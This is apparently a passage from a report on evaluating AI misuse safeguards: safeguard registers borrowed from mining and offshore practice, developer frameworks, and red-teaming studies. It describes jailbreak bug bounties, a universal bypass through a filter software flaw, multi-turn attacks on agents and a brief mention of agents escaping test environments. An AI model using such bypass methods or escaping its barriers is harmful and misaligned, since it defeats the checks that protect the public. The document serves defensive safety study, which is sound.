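A company's bow-tie diagrams, safeguard registers and test results can be information hazards too. Bostrom makes the general point that the better defenders identify their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary. He also warns that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because trying to conceal something suggests that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller partly because the British government tried to ban it.

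Full publication allows the most scrutiny. Because Hong and colleagues published their methods, readers can see how few people finished and which parts of a real attempt the trial left out. An advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks and authorised publication. Publishing a working jailbreak in full is much riskier because, even after one company has blocked it, it may still work on a competitor's service or on open models that nobody can force users to update.

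Redaction removes the most dangerous details, but it can also weaken the evidence. The experts who wrote the scoring rubric for the Beam trial left out several key indicators so that the rubric couldn't serve as a guide. The precaution was sensible, but it means a plan could earn a high score while missing something essential, and outside readers can't tell how much the omissions matter. Companies may also be tempted to remove results that are merely embarrassing. They can reduce suspicion by stating what kinds of information they removed and letting an independent reviewer compare the redacted and full versions.

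Disclosure to trusted parties lets a few people see everything. It worked for the DNA screening flaw, where the defenders could improve their methods. Mengesha proposes a similar division for emergency planning, in which a public authority would publish a library of crisis scenarios, while companies' detailed response plans could stay restricted to those who need them. However, each additional reader could leak the restricted material, and the public has to trust the reviewers' competence and independence.

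Some technical methods reduce the need for trust. The screening system SecureDNA can compare a customer's order with a database of dangerous sequences without revealing either one. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a claim without revealing the data behind it, could show that a particular model achieved a stated test result, but not that the test was good or that the model has no dangerous abilities.

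Most developers will need to publish some information about their safeguards and restrict the rest. They can publish what each safeguard is meant to achieve, how they tested it and how often it failed, while sharing the successful attacks only with reviewers and other companies that need to fix the same flaw. If they also withhold the failure rates, outsiders have little reason to believe that the safeguards work.

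### Stolen weights and agents

Stolen weights have some properties of a physical object. Beam has about 501 billion parameters, so even a compact copy, at one byte per parameter, would take up roughly 500 gigabytes. A thief has to move that file out of a data centre, and limits on outgoing data can slow the transfer or reveal it. Those limits would not stop someone from memorising a paragraph of instructions. The thief also needs powerful computers to run the model, which is why Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups.

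Stolen model weights can spread like other information. A state that steals them might keep them secret to preserve its advantage, which would limit their spread but might also keep the company from learning of the theft. If the thief posts them online, the result is much the same as an open release.

Agents that act on computer systems also differ from ordinary chatbots in that they can cause harm without anyone reading and understanding their answers, because an agent can supply the skill and take the action itself. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) calls this a move from "response risk" to "operational risk". In its tests, an agent received harmless work requests and then a risky one, and the attack succeeded in 44.4% of 1,403 judged cases.

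Agents can be easier to contain than instructions in some respects. A forbidden connection or a deleted file leaves a trace, so the top event is easier to observe. Engineers can restrict the agent's permissions, require a person to approve dangerous actions, or shut it down. They can often restore damaged files from backup, but they can't retrieve data the agent has already sent elsewhere. Unlike chlorine, an agent may also search for a way around its barriers, as the 2026 escapes from test environments showed.

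An agent connected to laboratory equipment could also weaken the skill barrier. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which scripts written by an OpenAI model successfully directed a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA. They recommend giving such agents as few permissions as possible and requiring human authorisation for safety-critical steps. GovAI proposes conditions under which a self-driving laboratory must stop an experiment and wait for review. The laboratory's operator would then control a barrier that does not depend on the user lacking skill in biology.

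## What a safeguard register records

A bow-tie diagram or a plain list shows which safeguards a company relies on, but not what condition they are in. The label "answer filter" stays the same if engineers loosen the filter, if the person who maintained it leaves, or if a new product sends its requests by another route. A safeguard register adds enough detail about each safeguard for someone to check it and to act when it fails.

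| Field | What the company records | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Task and path | The activity, and the threat or consequence that the safeguard acts on | Staff credit a filter with protecting stolen weights |
| Owner | One post with the authority to get the safeguard repaired | Each team assumes that another team maintains it |
| Performance standard | What the safeguard must do, how reliably and under what conditions | Two testers disagree about whether it works |
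| Dependencies | The systems, data and people it needs, and any safeguards that share them | One fault disables two safeguards that looked separate |
| Degradation factors | Conditions that could weaken it, and a control for each | Temporary exceptions become permanent |
| Evidence | Test results and logs, with the exact version tested | A report on an old version supports a new one |
| Last and next test | Dates, and the changes that require an earlier test | A pass from two years ago still counts |
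| Status | Whether it meets its standard today | Managers learn about a fault after an accident |
| Action on failure | What must stop, who orders it and who permits a restart | People debate what to do while the safeguard is down |

Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI could truthfully have listed monitoring among its safeguards, although it did not monitor every run in which models used tools. A register with an entry for each high-risk task would have shown which of these runs lacked monitoring, but only if someone had already recognised them as high-risk, since a register leaves out any task that nobody has identified.

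### Models from oil platforms and mines

UK law requires operators of offshore oil and gas installations to identify their safety-critical elements. These are the parts of an installation, including computer programs, whose failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one. A fire pump is a typical example. The operator keeps a record of these elements, and an independent, competent person checks that they are suitable and in good condition.

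Offshore engineers usually write a performance standard for each element. The standard covers what the element must do, how often it must be available, how reliably it must work, whether it can survive the accident it is meant to control, and what else it depends on. A fire pump that stops when the fire reaches it would fail the survival requirement. For an AI filter, the equivalent test might be whether it keeps screening requests when an attacker floods the service with traffic.

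Mining has a similar method called critical control management. The International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), an industry body, described it in its *Health and Safety Critical Control Management Good Practice Guide*, first published in 2015. A mining company first identifies the events it most needs to prevent. ICMM advises choosing them by their worst foreseeable consequences, because people are bad at judging the likelihood of rare disasters. The company then draws a bow-tie diagram for each event, selects the critical controls, and gives each one a performance standard and an owner. Each mine adapts the results to its own conditions.

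In ICMM's worked example on diesel fumes underground, the critical control is an enclosed cab that keeps the driver's exposure to diesel particulates well below the occupational limit. The air pressure in the cab must stay high enough to keep particulates out, an alarm must sound if the pressure drops too far, and the intake filter must be more than 99% efficient. Mechanics inspect the filter every 500 hours and replace it every 1,000.

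The target is for every inspection or test to be satisfactory, or for mechanics to finish the repair before the truck goes back to work. If 5% of the checks reveal ventilation faults that nobody fixes in time, the mine must shut down the operation, review the control or investigate. A maintenance supervisor reviews the records each week and reports to the maintenance superintendent, who owns the control. The superintendent reports to the mine manager, who owns the overall risk and decides what to do.

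*Improving PHA Outcomes to Better Manage Critical Controls in Mining Industry* (2024), a presentation about the mining company Rio Tinto, treats critical controls as synonymous with the oil industry's safety-critical elements. The two terms are close, but the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM) also accepts a human act as a critical control, whereas the offshore definition of a safety-critical element covers parts of the installation. An AI company would need the broader definition because some of its safeguards depend on a person reading a flagged request and deciding whether to allow it.

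### Choosing the critical safeguards

Nobody can give hundreds of safeguards the attention that the cab receives, so ICMM wants companies to select a "critical few". It asks whether a control is crucial to preventing the event or limiting its consequences, and whether another control would back it up. It also asks whether losing the control would significantly increase the risk even with the other controls in place, and whether it acts on several causes or consequences. A decision tree from the mining company BHP Billiton also includes whether the control is independent.

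In the biological-misuse example, the answer filter is critical on the jailbreak path if its warnings trigger the account closures. Losing the filter would then stop the closures too, leaving only refusal training.

These questions can give misleading answers when safeguards fail together. In the earlier example of three barriers that each fail 10% of the time, removing one multiplies the number of successful attacks by ten if the failures are independent, so each barrier is critical. If 20% of the failures are shared, removing one increases successful attacks by only about 29%. A team that assesses each barrier separately could then conclude that none is critical, although removing all three would let every attempt through. The team should also ask what would happen if the whole group failed, and give the shared cause its own control.

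Human review needs particular care. ICMM reproduces one member company's method for rating controls. Under this method, a control that relies mainly on people's skill and judgement is never adequate for the most severe events, however good the training. A control that people carry out within a strict system can be adequate if it has a documented procedure, fixed limits on authority, regular assessment of the operators and a way to verify the outcome. By this standard, having an expert read flagged conversations when time allows would not be an adequate safeguard against biological misuse.

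### What went wrong in mining

ICMM warned in 2015 that companies in other industries had called too many things controls, including management plans and risk-assessment techniques. Their diagrams became so complicated that the important controls got less attention. A decade later, mines still had trouble choosing which controls were critical. *What Do Incidents Tell Us About Critical Controls?* (Hassall, 2026) describes a selection process that depends mostly on consultation and subjective judgement, with little guidance on how to use evidence.

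Checks often failed to establish whether the control was working. Hassall gives the example of people working at height, who need to wear a harness attached to something solid. Many inspections cover the condition of the harness, the anchor points and the workers' understanding, but not whether the workers are attached. An AI company would make the same mistake if it confirmed that a filter was installed and staff were trained, but never tested the filter with a harmful request.

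A review of mining deaths in Queensland, Australia, found a similar problem. According to Create Digital, an engineering magazine, the companies had typically recognised the hazard and put controls in place, but the controls did not work as expected when needed.

The best figures come from construction, which has borrowed the method. *Determining the Reliability of Critical Controls in Construction Projects* (Selleck, Hassall and Cattani, 2022) draws on 186 investigation reports on serious and fatal incidents at four companies. On average, the relevant critical controls were in place 57% of the time and effective 41% of the time. Multiplying the two gives a reliability of about 23%, which matches the study's results, although its abstract gives 42%. Both figures are too low as estimates of everyday reliability, because incident reports leave out the occasions when controls prevented an incident.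 The gap between presence and effectiveness is more informative. In lifting operations, controls on workers' competency were in place 82% of the time but, when in place, were effective only 28% of the time.

Paperwork can hide this gap. Wilkinson's *Preventing Unwanted Events Critical Controls*, which draws on visits to ten Queensland mines and quarries, offers advice on getting a clear picture of controls "without getting bogged down in paperwork". The cab example in the 2015 guide, which Wilkinson helped to develop, has this problem, because all five of its verification activities review records or logs and none measures the particulates that reach the driver. Wolters Kluwer also describes sites where supervisors watch the work and managers review the procedures, but nobody combines their findings to judge whether a control is effective.

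It is uncertain whether the method reduces deaths. Hassall cites company reports from 2022 in which Newmont and Rio Tinto each announced four years without a fatality and credited their critical-control programmes. But deaths across ICMM's member companies later rose for a second consecutive year after a long decline, its chief executive told the trade magazine International Mining. Neither trend is strong evidence about the method, because the companies differ in many other ways and applied it to varying degrees.

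ICMM published a new edition of its critical control management guide in April 2026. *ICMM updates critical control management guide to strengthen mining safety* (Nkomfe, 2026) reports that the new edition merges the original guide with a separate one on implementation, strengthens the criteria for identifying and verifying critical controls, and adds checks on whether an organisation is ready to use the method. An AI company starting now would do well to begin with a few critical safeguards and test them directly, rather than fill in a large register from existing documents.

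### A sample entry

The entry below is an example with invented details. It describes a classifier that screens biological requests before a public model answers them. Besides the fields already described, it records whether the classifier is critical and what it does not cover. Young (2023), a consultant to the mining industry, puts a control's likely causes of failure, and ways to prevent them, in the performance standard, but this entry gives them their own row.

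| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Safeguard | Biology request classifier, version 7.2 |
| Task | Serving the model to the public through the company's app and programming interface |
| Path | Someone with an ordinary account uses a jailbreak to get help with a biological weapon |
| Not covered | Vetted biologists working on approved topics; anyone running stolen weights |
| Critical? | Yes. Account closure depends on its warnings, so losing it would leave only refusal training |
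| Owners | Head of public services owns the risk; head of misuse safeguards owns the classifier; a separate test team verifies it |
| Standard: accuracy | Misses fewer than 1% of harmful requests, with 95% confidence; blocks fewer than 0.5% of ordinary biology requests |
| Standard: attack | Skilled testers find no general bypass in 100 hours |
| Standard: coverage | Screens every request on every public product; if it does not respond within two seconds, the service refuses the request |
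| Dependencies | Request router; list of prohibited topics; computing capacity; training examples that it shares with the model's refusal training |
| Degradation factors and controls | Engineers loosen it after complaints (test team must approve changes); a new product bypasses it (deployment tool rejects products without it); attackers invent a new disguise (threat team sends new examples each week) |
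| Evidence | 14 September 2026: missed 4 of 1,000 harmful requests and blocked 31 of 10,000 ordinary ones. 18 September: testers found no general bypass in 120 hours. 21 September: coverage check found a trial voice product sending requests straight to the model |
| Next test | Coverage: daily. Accuracy and attack: 14 October, or before any change to the model or classifier |
| Status | Below standard on coverage since 21 September |
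| Action on failure | Coverage: head of public services turns off the affected product at once. Accuracy or attack: the same person limits detailed biology answers to vetted users within an hour. Test team must confirm the repair before a restart |

The accuracy standard includes a confidence level because a classifier can pass a test by luck. Four misses in 1,000 requests is a rate of 0.4%, but the true rate could be higher. The upper 95% confidence limit is about 0.9%, so the classifier passes. With five misses, the limit would be about 1.05% and the classifier would fail. This calculation applies only to requests like those in the test. Attackers look for requests unlike them, so the entry has a separate standard for attacks.

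ICMM recommends a traffic-light system for reports to managers. This entry would be red, even though the classifier passed every test of how well it recognises dangerous requests. The fault is in the product that bypassed it. The deployment tool should have rejected that product, so the company also needs to find out why the tool failed and whether other products got past it.

### What AI developers publish

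No frontier developer appears to have published a full safeguard register. Some may keep one internally, and there are good reasons not to publish every detail of a defence. Developers' public documents contain some of the same information, but they are mostly organised around models and risks and include little about the condition of individual safeguards.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines severe harm to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, much as ICMM advises choosing events by their consequences. The company documents why it considers a model's risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might undermine that reasoning, which resembles the part of a register that lists what could weaken a safeguard. The framework also lists measures for protecting unreleased weights, such as encryption and approval by several people. But it sets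 no pass mark or test date for any of them, and it assigns responsibility to companies and boards rather than to an owner for each safeguard.

OpenAI also prepares Safeguards Reports under its Preparedness Framework. These describe the safeguards it plans to use against severe harm, and its Safety Advisory Group uses them to advise the company's leaders. Of OpenAI's documents, these reports are the closest in subject to a register. However, the framework only lists possible ways to test whether the safeguards work, and does not commit the company to using those tests.

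Anthropic's earlier policy, replaced in February 2026, had two requirements that resembled fields in a safeguard register. For models that needed its stronger protections, the company had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk was still acceptable, and define how often it would review the system's performance. The current policy provides for periodic Risk Reports, which go through external review, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. A report can supply evidence about safeguards at a particular time, and a roadmap can describe planned improvements, but neither replaces a continuously updated record of who owns each safeguard, when they last tested it and whether it works today.

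Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers also write Model Reports. OpenAI describes its own as a record of the results of its risk assessment and mitigation. It considers updating the report every six months, but does not consider this update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. It also updates the report if it has reason to believe that the case for accepting the risk has been seriously undermined. A safeguard can get worse while the model stays the same, for example when someone publishes a new jailbreak. That might justify an update under the second rule, but only if OpenAI notices the problem and judges it serious enough.

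| Document | Register fields it contains | Register fields it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Types of harm and safeguard; conditions that could undermine the case for safety; responsibility at company level | Owner, pass mark, dependencies, test dates and status for each safeguard |
| OpenAI's Safeguards Reports | Planned safeguards against severe harm | A committed set of tests; a continuing record of status |
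| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Periodic evidence, with external review | A continuing record of each safeguard's owner, next test and status |
| Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap | Planned improvements | Evidence of current performance; action on failure |
| Model Reports under the EU Code, as OpenAI describes them | Results of assessment and mitigation; conditions for an update | Owner, next test and status for each safeguard |

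### Scores for twelve company frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas. One area, risk treatment, covers what safeguards a company will use, how it will show that they work and how it will monitor them.

| Company | Risk treatment | Overall |
|---|---|---|
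| Anthropic | 41% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 38% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 28% | 18% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 20% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% |
| Amazon | 23% | 18% |
| Meta | 20% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 16% |
| Cohere | 12% | 8% |
| Magic | 8% | 11% |
| Naver | 8% | 10% |
| xAI | 5% | 16% |
| Median | 21% | 18% |

A company that adopted the group's best provision for each criterion would score 54% for risk treatment, so the companies could improve considerably by copying one another.

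Measurable standards for misuse safeguards, such as a maximum jailbreak success rate, were among the hardest register fields to find, and no company scored above 10% for them. None scored above 25% for showing that those safeguards would meet the company's own thresholds. Only Microsoft clearly designated senior executives as risk owners. NVIDIA described a "comprehensive repository of potential hazards" linked to assets, but a list of hazards does not record whether the safeguards against them work.

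Companies were more willing to schedule tests of their models than of their safeguards. Anthropic got full marks for setting the frequency of its capability evaluations by both elapsed time and computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest score for monitoring whether safeguards stayed effective, at 43%.

These scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues did not judge whether the promised measures were any good or inspect internal practice, so a company with an excellent private register could score badly. The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework, and some of them helped develop the risk management approach behind the criteria. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not its 2026 replacement. They published their reasons and supporting quotations for every score, so readers can check them.

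Amazon's result suggests that companies could publish more without revealing much sensitive information. Amazon scored 74% for measures to protect model weights, the highest of the twelve companies, after describing its security in nearly three pages and naming the encryption standards it uses. Good encryption remains secure even when people know which method is used. A filter's test questions are more sensitive, but a company could withhold them and still publish the filter's pass mark, the date of its last test and the role responsible for fixing it.

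## Testing misuse safeguards before release

Until 2025, AI companies usually defended a release by arguing that the model had no dangerous capabilities. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI then said their most powerful models might have dangerous abilities in biology. A company that says this is relying on its safeguards and needs good evidence that they work. Much of that evidence comes from red teaming, in which people try to get past the safeguards and the company records how far they get.

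### Five steps for evaluating safeguards

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, divides the evaluation of misuse safeguards into five steps in its early 2025 *Principles for safeguard evaluation*.

The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve. If its usage policy forbids customers from using the model for cyberattacks, the safeguards must prevent that use. The developer should also specify which attackers the safeguards are meant to stop, since a filter that stops a curious student may not stop a trained chemist.

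The second step is to list the safeguards. System safeguards, such as filters, stop users from getting harmful help from the model. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, keep attackers off the service. Maintenance safeguards keep the others effective, for instance by finding and fixing new jailbreaks. The principles don't cover theft of the model's weights, so a developer has to assess that risk separately.

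Next, the developer gathers evidence. Besides red teaming, it can run a fixed set of known attacks or use AI to generate new ones. The Institute wants third parties to collect some of this evidence or assess what the developer has collected. The developer then plans when to test again.

In the last step, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify relying on the safeguards. The Institute recommends showing this reasoning to outside reviewers and perhaps publishing a redacted version. This step is the hardest because the principles don't include a pass mark. If skilled testers need 40 hours to get past a filter, the developer still has to decide whether 40 hours is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents a worked example, written with outside researchers, as one possible solution to this problem.

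### Measuring an attacker's effort

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose model could help someone cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards in place, the model adds no more than a chosen amount of expected harm each year. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks.

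Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represents the help a novice would need to cause harm. The choice of requests can change the result considerably. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) gave red teamers ten target questions about weapons. More than 30 of the submitted reports contained a substantial answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest.

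Red teamers then try to get the requests answered. A grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). For each red teamer, the developer plots a curve of time spent against the number of requests fulfilled.

Clymer and colleagues want these curves to underestimate the time a real attacker would need. Their red teamers can therefore tackle the requests in any order, see a score after each submission, and use any jailbreak that a novice could find or buy. The red teamers earn more when they succeed, and they own no shares in the company, because a shareholder might prefer the model to pass. The developer also drops red teamers who do much worse than the others.

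The developer tests account bans separately, because red teamers who keep losing accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, red teamers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite the identity checks. Experts adjust that time to account for illegal methods, which the red team can't try.

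The timing of jailbreak fixes also needs to be adjusted for the test. In the example, the developer patches its safeguards every 24 hours. A red teamer who found a jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests before the next patch, but a real attacker would have little use for so many answers in one day. The developer therefore also patches after every third fulfilled request during the test.

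Finally, the developer combines the individual curves and extends them beyond the end of the test. Extrapolating is risky because the curve may change shape. Time rises steadily with the number of requests if each one needs a new trick, but once someone finds a universal jailbreak, the remaining requests take almost no time.

### Turning effort into expected harm

The developer now has to work out how many attackers would give up. Clymer and colleagues calculate the expected harm in a year as

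*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the average harm from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to persist. The integral is the average chance of success. The developer does the calculation once with the safeguarded model and once with no model, and the difference is the harm the model adds.

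Safeguards enter the calculation by slowing attackers down. Suppose an attacker with an unguarded model makes *Q* useful requests a day, and that getting past the safeguards for *r* requests takes *E*(*r*) extra days. Then

*p*(guarded) at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p*(unguarded) at time *r*/*Q*

In other words, the attacker makes the same progress but takes longer.

This simplified example uses invented numbers. Ten people make an attempt each year. Six give up after 30 days, three after 90 and one after 180. Each makes one useful request a day. With an unguarded model, nobody can succeed in the first 15 days, and each further 15 days adds one percentage point to the chance of success. With no model, the most persistent person has a 1% chance and the others have none.

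The red team takes an average of one day to get each request answered. It would also lose an account after every four requests and need four days to replace it, which adds another day per request. A day's progress with the unguarded model therefore takes three days with the safeguards, so an attacker who persists for 90 days gets only as far as they would in 30 days with the unguarded model.

| Attackers each year | Give up after | Chance with no model | Chance with unguarded model | Chance with guarded model |
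|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 days | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 | 90 days | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 180 days | 1% | 11% | 3% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

If each success kills 100 people on average, the unguarded model adds 31 expected deaths a year (32 − 1) and the guarded model adds five (6 − 1). A developer with a threshold of six could release the guarded model.

This result depends heavily on the evasion time. The next table changes only that input.

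| What happens | Added expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Evasion takes two days per request, as tested | 5 |
| Attackers can replace banned accounts at once, so evasion takes one day | 10 |
| After 15 requests, attackers find a method that works on all the rest | 17 |
| Someone publishes a universal jailbreak, so evasion takes no time | 31 |

The attacker's first 15 requests take the same amount of time in the third case as in the first. A red team that stopped after 15 requests therefore couldn't tell the two cases apart, although one is below the threshold and the other is nearly three times above it.

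The most important assumption is that real attackers will need at least as much time to evade the safeguards as the red team did, both now and until the next test. That time can fall overnight if a single person posts a jailbreak. The number of attempts and the harm per success are also guesses, and may well be further from the truth, but they're unlikely to change that quickly.

Clymer and colleagues address this by keeping the red team working after release. If the estimated risk is heading towards the threshold, the developer must improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month. In a simulation with example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers still needed time to use the answers. That delay exists only for slow projects. Harms that need just a few requests could occur before anyone had time to react,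 and the researchers leave open what to do about them.

The case has other weak points. It depends on experts confirming that the model adds serious risk only along the path they studied, and on the model behaving in tests as it does in use. The claim that the safeguards will stay in place rests largely on the developer's own commitments, which the developer can rewrite, as Anthropic did with its scaling policy. The researchers call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but they think it is generally more useful than no model. That seems right as long as developers use it to identify which inputs matter and don't treat "five deaths" as a measurement.

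### A bug bounty for jailbreaks

Sharma and colleagues ran one of the largest published red-teaming exercises on misuse safeguards. They tested an input filter, which checked requests, and an output filter, which checked answers as the model wrote them. Anthropic offered a bug bounty of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417), and Anthropic paid out $95,000.

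None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine answered more than six at that level. When Sharma and colleagues required the same detail as an unguarded model, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant answered six across several reports. Many of the highest scores came from weaknesses in the grading, which credited long or general answers that would have been much less useful to an attacker.

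The participants had some advantages over a real attacker because Anthropic described the system to them and told them which of their answers had passed. But they had no financial reason to seek answers with more than half the detail an unguarded model would give. The Frontier Model Forum notes that results depend on how closely the test resembles real use, including the money at stake. Many developers therefore give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have.

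One participant appeared to find a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to an error in the software around the filters. After the output filter flagged an answer, the system could still send up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words). Testing the filter alone would have missed this error, so developers need to test the complete service as well as its parts.

Testing the parts separately is still useful because it shows what each one contributes. Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different versions of the system. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with refusal training. An input filter reduced this to 2%, and adding the output filter reduced it to 0.5%. On these prompts, refusal training added little, while the output filter stopped about three-quarters of what got past the input filter. The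 participants had written their prompts to beat the whole system, so attackers who concentrated on a single part might have done better.

### What zero successes can prove

For *n* independent trials with the same chance *p* of success, the chance of no successes is again (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest success rate still reasonably consistent with seeing none, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*. If a filter blocks all of 1,000 harmful requests, testers can be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than about 0.3% of similar ones. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 trials without a success.

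It is safer to count each person as a trial than each message. A red teamer may send thousands of messages while developing one attack, and each message builds on the last, so the messages aren't independent. If none of Anthropic's 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak, the upper limit on the success rate for similar people making a similar effort is about 1.6%, or up to 160 people in 10,000. Counting the software error as a success, as an attacker would, raises the limit to about 2.6%.

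Even this holds only if the trials resemble real attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic study, describes a test in which bounty participants made 569,000 attempts against a new set of filters without finding a jailbreak that answered every question in detail. Treating each attempt as an independent trial would put the success rate below about one in 190,000. But experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The statistical limit did not cover their attempts because they differed from those in the bounty.

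### Anthropic's newer classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues had found weaknesses in the earlier design, which judged requests and answers separately. They tried three replacements that judge each answer together with the request that led to it. The first uses a single classifier. The second checks every exchange with a low-compute classifier and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. The third, meant for everyday use, replaces the low-compute classifier with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal calculations.

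The red teamers had eight target questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
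| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The system with the probe had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, about 0.5 per 100,000 attempts compared with 1.9 for the earlier design. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. But the counts are small. If the new system were no better than the old one, 198,000 attempts would still turn up at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time, even if every attempt were independent. The comparison also wasn't fully controlled, since the systems guarded different models and the bounty's payments and questions changed along the way.

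The saving in computation is much clearer. The probe reuses calculations the model has already made and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. It also makes somewhat different mistakes from a separate classifier. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, and the probe and a classifier together blocked more attacks than two classifiers. This fits the earlier evidence that a second safeguard adds more when it uses different information.

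A bypass can also make a model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of questions right on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but got 49% and 32.3% under two of the attacks. A developer that counts every bypass as full access to the model would therefore overestimate the risk from some attacks. However, Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers could probably find methods that degrade the answers less.

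### The cost of false alarms

A filter that refused everything would pass any jailbreak test, so jailbreak results need to be read alongside refusal rates. The prototype in Anthropic's 2025 bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far from usable. The study's better-known figure, a 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals, belongs to a later version that the bounty participants never attacked. Anthropic tested that version automatically, on questions about chemical weapons, and it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts. The two results together therefore don't show that a filter with such a small increase in refusals withstood thousands of hours of human attacks.

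The 2026 study avoids this problem because Anthropic measured the refusal rate of the same system that people attacked. The company ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 2025 figure of 0.38%. But their own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement doesn't come from the new architecture.

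Even a low flag rate produces many false alarms when real attacks are rare. Suppose ten million requests include ten serious attempts to get weapons help. A filter that flags 0.05% of requests will flag 5,000, and at least 4,990 of them will be innocent. Most users lose little when one answer is blocked, but a single flag is poor grounds for closing an account or calling the police. This is one reason the account bans in the example safety case depend on repeated suspicious requests, and a human reviews the case before any report to the authorities.

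False alarms also affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more for questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The refusal rate could therefore be low on average but high for chemists and biologists. Developers should report false alarms separately for these users because they have the most legitimate need for the blocked subjects.

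### Government tests

Government testers can compare safeguards across companies, which a single developer's bounty can't do. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests of leading models. The report found that safeguards were improving, but that every system tested could still be bypassed and that protection varied between companies, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*.

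The finding shows that every tested system could be jailbroken, but not that the safeguards were useless, since a bypass counts whether it takes ten minutes or two months. By Clymer and colleagues' method, safeguards that take two months to bypass could deter most novices. To compare safeguards usefully, testers need to publish how long each bypass took, how skilled the testers were, and how much of the model's ability the bypass unlocked.

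### Are these really safety cases?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a March 2026 paper by three researchers in York, argues that AI researchers borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. Its main objection is that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin a safety case during design and update it until they retire the system. An aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Many AI safety cases instead rely on the fact that testers found nothing seriously wrong with the model.

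The criticism matters because AI researchers often justify using safety cases by citing safety cases' record in other industries. They can't rely on that record if they leave out the practices that produced it.

The misuse example partly answers the objection, because Clymer and colleagues continue red teaming throughout deployment, recalculate the risk, and commit the developer to act on the result. But their case starts with a finished model. If the test results were below the threshold, the case wouldn't require the developer to remove weapons documents from the training data, even if it could have done so cheaply.

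British safety regulation has a stricter principle, that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. An AI developer could combine the two approaches by never exceeding the threshold and also adding any further safeguard whose cost is reasonable. In the numerical example, a developer with five expected deaths and a threshold of six would still have to look for affordable ways to reduce expected deaths to four.

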